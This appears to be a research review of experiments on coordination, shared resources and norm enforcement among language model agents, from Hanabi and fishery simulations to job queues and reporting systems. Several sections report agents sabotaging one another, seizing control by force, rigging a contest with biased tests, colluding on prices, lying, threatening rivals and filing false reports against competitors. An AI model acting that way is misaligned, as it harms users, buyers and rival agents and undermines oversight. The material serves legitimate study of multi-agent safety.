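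They tested the method on Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see one another's cards but not their own and give limited hints about colour or number. The table shows average scores for two-player games, out of a maximum of 25.

| Training method | With its training partner | With a separately trained agent |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Self-play with Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
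| Self-play with an extra task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| Self-play with both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

One self-play agent used a particular colour hint to mean "discard your first card", but its partner took it to mean "play your second card". Other-Play removed most conventions of this kind, although training agents to predict whether their own cards were playable helped slightly more when each method was used alone. Some private conventions survived Other-Play. One agent used every colour hint to mean "play your fifth card", which works however the colours are relabelled. The agents in each pairing also came from the same laboratory and training method, so they differed much less from one another than rival developers' agents would.

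The best Other-Play agent also did better with human partners. Twenty members of a board game club averaged 15.75 points with it and 9.15 with a self-play agent.

Specialized training has since nearly solved this test. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best such methods score above 24 points and experienced human players above 20. The strongest language model agents average about 15, even with supporting software and lenient scoring. But this training requires a designer who knows the game and its symmetries in advance, and a general-purpose agent will face many situations that nobody has listed.

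### Language models from different developers

Hayler and colleagues tested language models, without special training, on nine small games. In one, Alice sees either a cat or a dog behind a wall, and Bob has to say which it is. They jointly gain 10 points if he is right and lose 10 if he is wrong. Alice can signal to Bob by switching a light on or leaving it off, which doesn't affect the score. She can also give up 5 points to remove the wall, which guarantees a net gain of 5.

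They would earn 10 by using the light if they shared a code. Without a shared code, Bob guesses right half the time and they earn zero on average. If p is the chance that both use the same code, signalling beats removing the wall only when 10p − 10(1 − p) is more than 5, so p must exceed 75%.

Leading models often signalled anyway, and pairs of different models scored well below 5. In one game, Google's Gemini 3 Pro used the light to mean a cat, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 took it to mean a dog. Each called its own reading the usual or natural one. Two much smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B, usually removed the wall.

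GPT-5.2 did worse when told that its partner was an identical copy. It removed the wall only about 5% of the time, down from about 75%. The rest of the time, it turned the light on regardless of which animal it saw, so the light conveyed nothing.

In another game, the players had to choose the same lever. One lever paid slightly more than the others (1.01), and a different one was marked with a big red arrow. When the models wrote programs to play the game, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 chose the arrow in all six runs, while Gemini 3 Pro reliably chose the higher payment. Either rule would work if both players followed it, but these two models would fail every time they were paired.

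Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 removed the wall more often when they reasoned for longer, but the newer GPT-5.6 Sol removed it far less often than GPT-5.2, so better reasoning does not reliably solve the problem.

Models coordinate better when one option clearly stands out, which the economist Thomas Schelling called a focal point. In *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) gave models 28 multiple-choice questions that earlier researchers had put to people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. Their main test pooled models from Meta, Alibaba and OpenAI, so it is relevant to agents from rival developers. When asked to coordinate, the models agreed about as often as people on the Amsterdam questions but clearly less often on the Nottingham ones. The models favoured options in central positions, while people used cultural cues. When asked to choose whatever was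 most culturally relevant to humans, the models matched or exceeded the human level.

Much of this agreement probably arises because the models were trained on text about the same cultures. But models from one family agreed more often than the mixed group did. *For Your Eyes Only* (2026) found the same pattern in a game where one model instance has to convey a word to another. Pairs of different models did consistently worse than pairs of the same model.

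### Agreeing on principles in advance

Hayler and colleagues also gave every agent the same short text instructing it to reject any plan that depends on an arbitrary convention. In the cat and dog game, the models then consistently removed the wall and collected 5 points. Across the nine games, the text reduced failures in six for Grok 4.1 Fast and in five for GPT-5.2. It helped models that wrote programs much less than models that chose each move.

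This etiquette is written in ordinary language, and rival developers could adopt it without revealing how their agents work. But agents that had agreed on a single sentence, such as "light on means cat", would have earned 10 points instead of 5. The etiquette also made agents too cautious in games where they could have built up a convention as they played. It is most useful as a fallback for situations that no specific standard covers.

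### Two countries' driving rules

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* describes an experiment in which AI agents trained on incompatible driving conventions often failed to clear a path for emergency vehicles. Researchers trained one version of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to pull over to the right, as in the United States, and another to pull over to the left, following Indian conventions. GPT-4 wrote the training examples, and people reviewed them. A vision model then described traffic scenes to both versions, and each chose an action. The two versions failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations (77.5%), while models without this training failed in 2 of 40 (5%).

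The gap is far too large to be chance, but the researchers created the conflict deliberately, using a single developer's model, so the result doesn't show how often rival developers' agents would hold incompatible rules. A car can also find out which country it is in, whereas two agents meeting on a server may have no such fact to settle which rule applies. More troublingly, the result implies that training can make each agent better suited to its home setting and worse at dealing with agents from elsewhere.

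### Conventions that grow out of repeated meetings

Agents that keep meeting may be able to develop a common rule. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, tested this with the naming game. At each step, two agents drawn at random from a population of 24 each choose a letter from a list of ten. Both gain 100 points if the letters match and lose 50 if they differ. Each agent sees only its own last five meetings, and the prompt does not mention a wider population.

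With each of the four models tested, the population settled on a single shared letter, and with three of the models this took about 15 rounds or fewer. Populations of up to 200 agents also settled on one letter. No agent proposed a rule for the whole group or had an incentive to create one.

The winning letter was often predictable, even when individual agents had no initial preference. With only Q and M to choose from, Llama 3.1 picked M 50.8% of the time on its first move, which is consistent with no bias. A bias appeared once agents had a history. After two failed meetings in which it had played M and then Q, the model chose M 85% of the time. When it had played Q and then M instead, it chose Q only 45% of the time. Small asymmetries like this, which a developer would miss by testing its agent alone, accumulated until most populations settled on M.

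Ashery and colleagues then added committed agents that always used the losing letter. The share needed to overturn an established convention ranged from 2% (one agent in 48) to 67% (16 in 24), depending on the model and on which letter the population already used. In Llama 3.1 populations, the weaker convention collapsed without any committed agents. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) reports a case between these extremes, in which six committed agents in a population of 24 converted the whole population within 162 interactions. A company that can run many copies of its agent could use the same method to impose a convention that suits it.

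Critics argue that such results may reflect what the models learned about naming games in training, and that repeating a successful word is trivial. In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), the experimenters answer that this criticism overlooks the group biases and tipping points. For two agents that need to agree, it hardly matters whether their skill comes from published experiments, though it matters more if they face a problem unlike anything in those experiments.

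*In Search of Machine Normativity* (Anagnou and Salge, 2026) objects that the experimenters supplied the incentive by awarding points for matching. It also discusses a follow-up, *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025), which simulated larger populations. Above a certain size, every population that agreed chose the same word. That size ranged from two agents to about ten thousand, depending on the model and the words. In a large enough population, the models' built-in tendencies can therefore determine the convention before the agents meet.

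### Mixing models in one population

Ashery and colleagues used only one model in each population. Minegishi, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Who Is the Influencer?*, mixed three models in equal numbers and filled each model's memory with a different meaningless label. Their prompt offered no reward and did not make agreement a goal, but the populations still converged. This weakens the objection that convergence depends on incentives supplied in the prompt.

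Most of these populations combined large, medium and small models from one family. In all seven families, the most capable model's label won most often. When only two models competed, the larger one's label won between 67% and 83% of the time. Minegishi and colleagues attribute this to how consistently a model repeats the majority label in its memory. A large model keeps using its label for longer, so smaller models encounter that label more often and adopt it.

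One set of runs combined models from two developers: Google's Gemma 4 31B and two similarly sized Qwen models from Alibaba. Their labels won 39%, 36% and 25% of the time, close to the one-third expected by chance. Models from two developers can therefore reach a shared convention through repeated contact, at least when the labels are meaningless and no agent has a stake in which one wins. None of these runs paired one developer's strong model with another's weak one. If the pattern within model families also holds across developers, the developer with the strongest model would usually set the convention.

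### A shared rule need not be a fair one

That advantage is harmless while the labels are meaningless, but most sharing rules favour someone. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) includes a game in which two players get 10 and 7 if both choose A, 7 and 10 if both choose B, and nothing otherwise. Always choosing A is an equilibrium, although alternating together between A and B would give each player an average of 8.5. A population that settles on A coordinates successfully, but the first player always gets more than the second.

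Similar training might also give agents similar ideas of fairness. In *Normative Common Ground Replication (NormCoRe)*, Deck, Allmendinger and colleagues (2026) had groups of AI agents choose a rule for distributing income before they knew which income class they would be in. Like the human groups in the original experiment, the agents preferred to maximize total income while guaranteeing a minimum for the worst-off, and they chose this rule more consistently than people had. But their judgments varied with the underlying model and the language used to describe them, so agents from rival developers could still disagree about which division is fair.

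Even a fair convention may not last if an agent can gain by breaking it. In the lever and naming games, a player that abandons an established convention immediately loses points. But an agent that takes turns at a shared queue may gain by also submitting jobs during the other agent's turns.

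## Experiments on AI agents sharing a resource

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduces GovSim, a simulation in which language model agents can gain, at least for a while, by taking more than their share of a common resource.

### Five agents and a lake

Five agents share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month they privately choose how much to catch, then see one another's catches and talk. The remaining fish double, up to 100 tons. If fewer than 5 tons remain, the stock never recovers. Together the agents can take 50 tons a month indefinitely, which is 10 tons each. Two other versions use the same arithmetic for sheep on a shared pasture and factories that pollute a river.

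If one agent takes 20 tons while the others take 10 each, 40 tons remain, which double to 80. To restore the full stock, the agents must leave 50 tons the next month, so each can take only 6. Over the two months, the greedy agent catches 26 tons instead of 20, the others catch 16 each, and the group catches 10 tons less in total.

Piatti and colleagues ran each model 15 times, always with five copies of the same model. OpenAI's GPT-4o did best and kept the resource going for all 12 months in eight runs. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus did so in seven runs and GPT-4-turbo in six. Most of the other models never made it to 12 months, and many used up the resource in the first month.

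These failures seem to come more from poor foresight than from greed. When the researchers asked models, outside the game, how much of the resource to take, even the best model chose a sustainable amount only about 30% of the time. A model's score on this test closely predicted how long its groups lasted.

The better models overused the resource by about 22% more when agents couldn't talk to each other. Survival lengthened by four months on average with a prompt based on universalization, the moral test of asking "what if everybody does that?" The prompt told agents that the resource would shrink if everyone took more than a stated amount. Since this also gave agents the sustainable amount, the experiment doesn't show whether the gain came from moral reasoning or from being told the answer.

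*Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues, 2025) found results that fit the simpler explanation. Five copies of GPT-4o-mini took 20 tons each and emptied the lake in the first month without the prompt, but with it they lasted all 12 months and caught exactly the sustainable maximum. A second replication, *[Re] Cooperate or Collapse*, also largely reproduced the original results on model size.

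Piatti and colleagues also tested whether an established norm could survive a greedy newcomer. Four GPT-4o agents had three months to settle into a pattern before a fifth joined, told to maximize its own profit and ignore the others' welfare. The number of runs that lasted the full year fell from eight to five out of 15. That drop could easily be due to chance, but catches also became much less equal. In some runs, the original four talked the newcomer into taking less.

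The 2024 survival rates are now largely outdated. By 2025, groups of DeepSeek-V3 copies survived every fishery run and caught 99.5% of the sustainable maximum.

### Mixing two developers' models

Curvo and colleagues then put different models in the same lake. They used only a few runs per mixture.

| Agents | Average months survived, out of 12 |
|---|---|
| 5 DeepSeek-V3 | 12 |
| 4 DeepSeek-V3, 1 GPT-4o-mini | 12 |
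| 3 DeepSeek-V3, 2 GPT-4o-mini | 6.3 |
| 2 DeepSeek-V3, 3 GPT-4o-mini | 1.0 |
| 1 DeepSeek-V3, 4 GPT-4o-mini | 1.3 |
| 5 GPT-4-turbo | 12 |
| 4 GPT-4-turbo, 1 GPT-4o-mini | 3.7 |

The agents fish before they first talk, so they may agree on a norm too late. If each GPT-4o-mini agent takes 20 tons in the first month and each DeepSeek agent takes 10, a group with two GPT-4o-mini agents leaves 30 tons in the lake, and a group with four leaves only 10. Talking changed behaviour where enough fish remained. In one exchange, a DeepSeek agent proposed a limit of 10 tons each, and the GPT-4o-mini agent that had taken 20 agreed on condition that everyone else did the same.

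In the last two rows of the table, GPT-4-turbo had a perfect record with its own copies, but its groups collapsed within about four months when a single weaker model joined. DeepSeek-V3 coped with the same weaker model. Developers who tested each model only with its own copies would have missed this difference, because copies of either model never take too much.

Many researchers still test one model at a time. *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses a single model in each GovSim team so that differences in ability don't create leaders, followers or victims. That is sensible for other research questions, but rival developers need to know about those effects. GovSim also gives every agent equal rights, as *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) points out, whereas real agents may have very unequal access to a server.

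### Letting agents vote on a rule

GovSim's agents know how the resource works. *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (Gupta, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) makes the problem harder by not telling agents how their actions affect their earnings. Each agent chooses how much effort to put into fishing and consumes a fixed amount of its earnings every round. The run ends when the stock collapses, any agent starves, or 50 rounds have passed.

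The agents had two ways to develop a norm. In social learning, they saw how well some of the others had done and could imitate the successful ones. In voting, each agent proposed a rule in ordinary language and the group picked one. Gupta and colleagues removed these channels in turn for groups of DeepSeek-R1, GPT-4o or Qwen3-32B:

| Channels available | Average rounds survived |
|---|---|
| Neither | 16.2 |
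| Social learning only | 17.6 |
| Voting only | 27.1 |
| Voting only, agents prompted to start selfish | 38.2 |

Social learning alone did little, probably because the agents that looked most successful were often those that had just taken the most. Voting worked better, but not for every model. With voting alone, GPT-4o groups lasted only 16.7 rounds, while groups of the other two models averaged 32.3.

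Some groups that started out altruistic also showed too much restraint, catching so little when fish were plentiful that a member starved. DeepSeek-R1 did best in these conditions because it kept adjusting its rule and cautiously raised the target later in the run, while GPT-4o hardly changed its target. A developer that hard-codes a polite request rate for a server would face the same problem when the server gets faster.

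Agents may also reject a rule they need. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), five agents write rules for a shared fishery as short computer programs and vote on them. In the harder versions, the lake can barely support all five agents or can't support them at all. The agents wrote rules that would have saved the group, then voted them down. Longer reasoning helped somewhat, as did a starting reserve.

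### Why large groups do worse

Better foresight can't remove a real conflict of interest. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studies a problem much like the job queue. Many users' assistants draw on one online service, which slows down for everyone if they send requests too often. The assistants are anonymous and can't negotiate.

The researchers asked Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini to write strategies, some for a selfish user and some for a user who cares about the group. Each model then turned its strategies into code. The simulation had 512 users, whose assistants played in randomly formed groups. After each set of games, users tended to copy the model and attitude of users who had earned more. The population mixed models from three developers, although all three were small, cheap versions.

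In the game with a shared resource, groups of four ended up with 91% of the best possible welfare and groups of 64 with only 15%. In the groups of four, 44% of users had selfish assistants, compared with 81% in the groups of 64.

The payoffs explain much of the difference. If everyone shows restraint, the group uses half the stock, which then grows back completely. An agent that extracts intensively gets twice as much that round, whatever the size of the group. In a group of four, one such agent cuts the next round's stock by about 16%, which hurts the agent itself and is easy for the others to notice. In a group of 64, the cut is less than 1%. Small groups also sometimes consist entirely of cooperative assistants, which earn a lot and attract imitators.

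Even when all 64 assistants used Gemini strategies written to serve the group, they achieved only about half of the possible welfare. The strategies were fixed in advance, and real users don't switch products as readily as the simulated ones. But the result fits the theory for radios, in which a system limits its use of a shared resource only if it bears enough of the harm from its own overuse.

### When agents act alike

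Anthropic gave agents jobs to submit to a system with limited capacity, and gave them no other way to coordinate. The agents soon wrote programs that requested a slot 30 times a second. In one run, they made 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117 jobs. Anthropic doesn't report how many jobs a more restrained group would have completed, so it is unclear how many jobs the excess requests prevented.

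Anthropic presents this as a failure caused by conformity. Copies of a model in similar situations tend to make the same choice, so if one makes a bad decision, the others are likely to make it too. In another experiment, 18 of 30 agents working on a game independently chose the same name, "mvp-game-loop", for their branch of the code. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma where agents could communicate, they all settled on the same strategy and then defected at the same time.

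Agents can flood a queue because they behave alike and retry at the same moment, or because each gains by asking more often. Random back-off would spread out the simultaneous retries, but it would not restrain agents that gain from extra requests. Anthropic suggests a central forum where agents could agree on protocols, though it notes that success would depend on the agents' instructions and on how willing the model is to collaborate.

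Mori and Johnson (2026), in *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, tested models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic in a game that combines both problems. In the main comparison, four agents decide each round whether to request a resource that can serve two of them. An agent scores 1 if it requests the resource and there is room, or if it holds back and the resource is overloaded. Otherwise it loses 1. The agents can't communicate.

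The larger models overloaded the resource in 72.5% of rounds and the smaller ones in 53.8%. If each agent had tossed a coin, the rate would have been 31.25%. Mori and Johnson argue that agents with similar reasoning make the same choice at the same time, and that more capable models may do this more.

The coin toss is a demanding comparison, however, because selfish agents would not stick to it. If the other three toss coins, an agent that requests wins half the time and one that holds back wins only one time in eight, so each has a reason to request more often. In the equilibrium where all four choose at random with the same probability, each requests about 65% of the time and the resource is overloaded in 57% of rounds. The smaller models' results were therefore close to those expected of selfish agents, and only the larger models' results need another explanation. Similar reasoning may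 explain them, but Mori and Johnson acknowledge that the runs also differed in the personalities they assigned to agents and in how they added randomness.

*Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (Johnson, 2026) reports that model diversity and learning increase overload when a resource can serve fewer than about half the agents, and reduce it when the resource can serve more. Johnson used seven agents built on very small, old models such as GPT-2.

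The finding about scarcity depends on Johnson's baseline of "identical" agents, a formula in which each agent requests at random, independently of the others, with exactly the probability that matches demand to capacity. Real copies of a model would not behave like that. When Johnson let identical agents learn, they did worst of all under scarcity, because they could all make the same choice at once. His results are therefore better evidence for independent random choices than for having everyone use the same model.

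In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, an essay for the Cooperative AI Foundation, Anderson (2026) recommends monitoring a group of agents with a model from a different family. He reasons that if something in a shared environment leads one copy of a model to misbehave, other copies there are likely to do the same.

### Three instructions for one codebase

Anthropic also created a conflict in which only one agent could succeed, unlike a queue, which can eventually serve everyone. It gave three copies of the same Claude model access to one Python program and told each to translate it into a different programming language. At first, none of them knew that the others existed. Anthropic observed them for four hours and repeated the experiment 120 times for each model.

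It sorted the episodes by how they ended:

- **Force:** one agent locked the others out.
- **Passivity:** all but one agent refused to take any further part.
- **Truce:** all the agents agreed to a resolution, for instance by standing down.
- **Unsettled:** the conflict was still going on when time ran out.

Every model began by assuming that the others were obstructing it on purpose, and the agents sabotaged one another's work while protecting their own. Most episodes with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled, while most with Opus 4.8 and the more capable Mythos models settled within two hours. Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98% of its episodes. In many of the successful cases, agents worked out that the others had conflicting instructions and no hostile intent. They then apologized in notes attached to the code, cleaned up the damage and asked for a human to step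 in.

The 98% figure counts only final outcomes, so it makes Mythos 5 look gentler than it was. In some episodes, one agent first won by force, then reversed this and negotiated. An agent is in a stronger bargaining position once it has shown that it can shut the others out, just as the weak radio system in the earlier example got a better deal when it could do more damage.

Some truces also went against users' interests. In several episodes, Mythos 5 agents agreed to hold a contest and keep the version of the program that performed best. The agent translating the program into Rust looked for tests that would seem neutral but favour Rust. The losing agents accepted the result, so two of the three users did not get what they had asked for, and no one had consulted them. Asking a human to decide is better than either a contest or a lockout, but counting truces does not distinguish it from a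 contest.

Agents can avoid conflicts over a shared resource by dividing up the work. When Anthropic had up to 80 agents build a computer game together, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 agents often edited the same files and then abandoned changes that clashed. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents mostly kept to their own files, so they avoided clashes but hardly worked together. Only Sonnet 5 agents shared files extensively and still got most of their changes accepted. Because the agents had a common goal, the test measures coordination more than restraint in using a shared resource.

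### Cooperation that harms outsiders

Agents that are good at restraint can use it against other people. Anthropic ran a pricing game in which three to eight agents bought a product at the same wholesale price and each tried to maximize its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they began colluding almost immediately and had agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When Anthropic removed all direct communication, they matched prices to the penny by reading a public board of listings.

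Anthropic calls both cases collusion. The second is less clear-cut, because competition can also make prices identical. If sellers keep undercutting one another, they all end up charging just above cost. Whether the second case was collusion depends on how high the matching prices were, which Anthropic doesn't report.

An example with invented figures shows how a high price can hold without an agreement. Three sellers pay 10 per unit for a product, and 90 buyers will each pay up to 20 for one unit and choose the cheapest seller. If all three charge 20, each sells to 30 buyers and earns 300 a round. A seller that cuts its price to 19 gets all 90 buyers and earns 810 that round, but it earns nothing afterward if the others respond by permanently cutting their prices to 10. The high price therefore lasts if 300/(1 − δ) is at least 810, which requires a discount factor δ of at least about 0.63.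 With eight sellers, the minimum rises to 0.86.

The same threat keeps two radios in their own halves of a band. The two agents at the queue finish more jobs when both make requests slowly, and nobody loses, but when the three sellers all charge 20, the 900 they gain each round comes entirely from the buyers.

To tell cooperation from collusion, a developer has to look at the effects on people who are not taking part, as well as at how well the agents get along. Some cases will be hard to classify. For example, agents that share a server smoothly among themselves may also keep a newcomer's jobs waiting, which helps the established agents' users and harms the newcomer's users.

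Measures against one failure can encourage another. A forum might stop agents from flooding a queue, but it would give sellers a place to fix prices. Training involves a similar trade-off. Anderson reports that after Anthropic trained Claude to resist exploitation by hostile agents, Claude lied, formed illegal cartels, threatened rivals and refused to pay refunds in Vending Bench Arena, a test in which AI agents run competing businesses. Anthropic attributed this behaviour to the combination of that training and business-specific training, and the behaviour disappeared when Anthropic left both out for Opus 4.8. Anderson expects the opposite danger from training agents mainly to work in teams, since they may learn to put a group's goals above their own instructions.

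### Would rivals' agents be less alike or less trusting?

The main limitation of Anthropic's experiments is that every agent was a Claude model. In the codebase test, all three agents were copies of the same version. Agents from rival developers would differ in their training, tools and instructions.

Agents built by rival developers would probably be less alike than agents from a single developer, though by how much is uncertain. Anthropic expects real-world agents to vary more than its own did, but still to behave more like one another than people would. Gupta and colleagues found that models from the same provider tended to be similar in how uniform their groups' norms were. Which model a group used mattered more than whether its agents started out selfish or altruistic.

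Less similarity between agents would help in some of these situations and hurt in others. Rivals' agents might be less likely to flood a queue in the same second or to settle on the same high price without communicating. But they might find it harder to reach a truce, because each has to recognize when the other is apologizing or making an offer.

It is not clear that agents from rival developers would trust one another less than copies of the same model do. In the codebase test, the agents suspected sabotage even though they were copies of one model. In the mixed fishery, GPT-4o-mini accepted a limit proposed by another developer's model after a single round of conversation. That proposal was honest and sensible, but an agent so easily persuaded might also accept a limit that favours the agent proposing it.

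Two of Anthropic's other tests suggest that the models trust too much in some cases and too little in others. In the first, an agent made decisions based on reports from four sources, one of which sometimes lied. When that source lied often, Mythos 5 still chose correctly about 85% of the time, while Sonnet models fell to about 62%. In the second, four agents had to choose between two options, and only individual members knew the decisive facts. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time and groups of other models only 17% to 36%, although a single agent with all the facts was almost always right.

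Agents from rival developers that share a queue would need to believe a competitor whose job is urgent and doubt one that always claims to be in a hurry. Making agents more suspicious across the board would keep them from accepting false claims, but they would also reject more true ones. Competition may still push developers to do this, because a company whose agent keeps losing out to a rival's false claims will want a less trusting agent.

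The truce rate for Mythos 5 can't be assumed to hold for agents from three companies, because the agents in that test were copies of each other. Repeating the codebase test with one agent from each company would show how much of the rate depended on this. Telling only some of the agents who built the others would separate the effect of being different from the effect of knowing it.

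## Experiments on reporting and punishing violations among AI agents

The agents in the fishery and job-queue experiments had no formal way to act against an agent that took too much. Many online platforms remove offenders after users report violations. In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, Ye and Steinhardt (2026) tested whether competing AI agents could police one another this way. Some agents used the reports to remove rivals that had done nothing wrong.

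### Three competitions with a reporting tool

| Environment | How agents compete | Source of the norms |
|---|---|---|
| Social media marketing | Each agent advertises a product, and 64 simulated users vote for the posts they prefer | Meta's advertising policies |
| Competing chatbots | Two agents answer the same request, and five simulated users pick the better answer | OpenAI's usage policies and terms |
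| Fishery | Agents harvest from one lake that restocks itself, as in the game by Piatti and colleagues | A United Nations code for responsible fishing |

Half of the agents were compliant and half were bad. Each run lasted up to 15 rounds, with 16 to 64 agents in the first two environments and 4 to 20 in the fishery. Any agent could report any other and give a written reason. A removed agent earned nothing for the rest of the run.

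Ye and Steinhardt made bad agents in two ways. They fine-tuned some on bad advice and insecure code unrelated to the three environments, because earlier research had found that such narrow training can make a model misbehave more widely. They gave others one of three prompts. The mildest told the agent to win at all costs, and the harshest told it to get rivals removed with invented reports. Nearly all the agents ran on one Qwen model rather than on models from rival developers. A repeat of the basic test with an OpenAI model gave similar results.

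GPT-5-mini judged whether each agent had broken a norm by reading its last three rounds, including its private reasoning. An agent with one clear violation counted as a violator for the whole run. This judge agreed with a more expensive one on 81% to 89% of agents, but missed 20% to 24% of the violators that the expensive one found. Ye and Steinhardt therefore consider their violation rates conservative. The missed violations also inflate the count of false reports, since some of the agents that seemed to be falsely accused had probably broken a norm.

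### Why removing every accused agent fails

Under the first rule tested, any report immediately removed its target. In marketing and the chatbot competition, the fine-tuned bad agents accused compliant rivals so often that compliant agents were removed almost as fast as violators. Nobody had trained these bad agents to misuse reports, but one marketing agent reasoned that it is "always good to eliminate competition".

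The marketing result is easier to interpret than the one from the chatbot competition. Agents in the competition rarely thought about reporting at first, so the researchers gave all of them a hint to think about improving their place on the leaderboard and about whether their last opponent had broken a norm. The hint put both ideas in the same sentence, which may have suggested the link between them.

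In the fishery, the fine-tuned bad agents' reports were mostly accurate. The lake can replace at most 225 fish a round, and one agent may take up to 100, so a heavy harvester leaves far fewer fish for everyone else. Removing a compliant agent would also leave more fish, but removing a heavy harvester leaves even more, so a self-interested agent has reason to report the same agents as one following the norm. Accurate reporting is also easier in the fishery because every agent sees the others' catches, whereas recognising a deceptive advertisement takes judgement.

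Agents given the aggressive prompts made many false reports even in the fishery. With the mildest of these prompts, reports removed most agents within three rounds, before the state of the fish stock could matter.

### Checking reports and scoring the reporters

The second mechanism improves on the first by checking each report. A very small language model reads the accused agent's recent actions and removes the agent only if it finds a clear violation. But a false accuser faces no penalty and can report the same agent again next round, which gives the checker another chance to make a mistake. If the checker wrongly found a violation in 10% of its checks on innocent agents, independently each time, an innocent agent accused in 14 rounds would have a 77% chance of removal.

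The third mechanism also removes any agent whose report the checker rejects. This stops repeated false reports, but the penalty is the same for an honest mistake as for systematic abuse.

The fourth gives every agent a reliability score based on its record as a reporter:

ρ = (2 + v) / (3 + v + f)

Here v is the number of an agent's reports that the checker confirmed, and f is the number that it rejected. A new agent starts with a score of 2/3. Each report adds the reporter's score to a running total for the accused, and the checker looks at the case only when the total reaches 2/3. A new agent can therefore trigger a check with a single report, while a discredited agent has to report the same target repeatedly or have other agents report it too. A low score limits how often an agent can expose others to a wrong conviction, but doesn't remove the agent.

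An agent can still launder its score by mixing true reports with false ones. Two accurate reports for each false one keep it at 2/3 indefinitely. The fifth mechanism therefore makes each false report count more than the last, with weights of 3, 6, 9 and so on:

ρ = (2 + v) / (3 + v + 3(1 + 2 + … + f))

The table follows an agent that begins with false reports only.

| False reports | Simple score | Escalating score | Accurate reports needed to return to 2/3: simple | The same: escalating |
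|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 2 | 6 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.17 | 4 | 18 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 6 | 36 |

After three false reports, the agent would have to accuse the same target twice to trigger a check under the simple score, and seven times under the escalating one. An agent that files 300 reports can make 100 of them false under the simple score without its score ever falling below 2/3, but only 9 under the escalating one.

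Ye and Steinhardt prove that the escalating score of any agent that makes false reports at a steady rate eventually falls to zero. They present this as protection against abuse, but it also applies to honest agents that make mistakes. An agent that is wrong 5% of the time has a score of 0.68 after 100 reports and 0.20 after 1,000. Runs of 15 rounds are too short to reveal the problem. A permanent system would have to let old errors expire, which would also help patient abusers. The theory of noisy monitoring describes a similar trade-off over false alarms.

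### No mechanism won everywhere

Ye and Steinhardt compared the share of violators removed with the share of compliant agents removed as each run went on. On their measure, a score of 1 is no better than removing agents at random, and a score of 2 roughly means that the share of violators removed was twice that of compliant agents. They tested twelve combinations of environment and bad agent, six of which are in the table.

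| Environment and type of bad agent | Remove on report | Check first | Also remove false accusers | Simple score | Escalating score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marketing, fine-tuned | 1.33 | 1.89 | 1.95 | 2.30 | 2.76 |
| Marketing, told to abuse reports | 0.91 | 1.34 | 3.00 | 1.63 | 1.94 |
| Chatbots, fine-tuned | 1.10 | 1.89 | 0.72 | 1.41 | 2.39 |
| Chatbots, told to abuse reports | 0.74 | 1.36 | 6.83 | 1.62 | 1.83 |
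| Fishery, fine-tuned | 3.14 | 3.76 | 4.23 | 7.65 | 4.47 |
| Fishery, told to abuse reports | 0.92 | 0.92 | 2.45 | 1.56 | 2.23 |

Removing false accusers worked best against agents told to abuse reports, because those agents accused so freely that they soon exposed themselves. It did worse than random removal against fine-tuned chatbots. Simply checking reports worked best in both marketing and the chatbot competition when agents had only been told to win. In that marketing test, removing false accusers caught as many violators as the escalating score did, but removed about twice the share of compliant agents.

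The escalating score came first or second in 11 of the 12 combinations, so it is the safest choice for an operator that doesn't know what kind of agents it will face. But small differences in the table mean little. Each figure comes from eight random seeds, and when the researchers retested the same escalating score with four seeds, its result for fine-tuned marketing agents was 3.40 instead of 2.76.

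### Will agents pay to punish?

These agents lost nothing directly by filing a report. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied agents that had to spend tokens on enforcement. In their public goods game, seven agents each receive 20 tokens a round and decide how many to put into a common project. The game multiplies the contributions by 1.6 and divides the result equally, so an agent gets back only 0.23 of each token it contributes, although the group gains. In each of 15 rounds, agents choose between a group without sanctions and one where each member gets 20 more tokens to spend on rewarding or punishing the others. Each token spent this way either gives another member 1 token or takes away 3.

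If all seven agents join the sanctioning group and one contributes nothing, that agent keeps 20 tokens and loses 4.6 in project earnings, a gain of about 15.4. If the other six each spend one token on punishing it, the free rider loses 18, more than it gained. If one of the six leaves the punishing to the others, the free rider loses only 15 and still comes out ahead. Enforcement is therefore also a shared good, because each agent benefits from it but saves a token by leaving it to the others.

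Llama-3.3-70B contributed 18.7 tokens on average, about the same as people in an earlier experiment (18.3), and GPT-4o contributed 13.7. OpenAI's reasoning models contributed less. o1-mini contributed the least, averaging 5.4 tokens, and gave five or fewer in 69% of its choices. But o3-mini gave more when set to reason for longer, averaging 9.3 tokens at the lowest setting and 12.6 at the highest, though the last figure comes from a single run. Reasoning may therefore explain only part of the gap between the reasoning models and the others.

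People punished 1.66 times for every reward they gave, but every model used rewards more often. A reward moves a token from one agent to another, while a punishment destroys four, so relying on rewards lost the group fewer tokens. Rewards may not deter an agent that gains more by free-riding than others are willing to give it in rewards.

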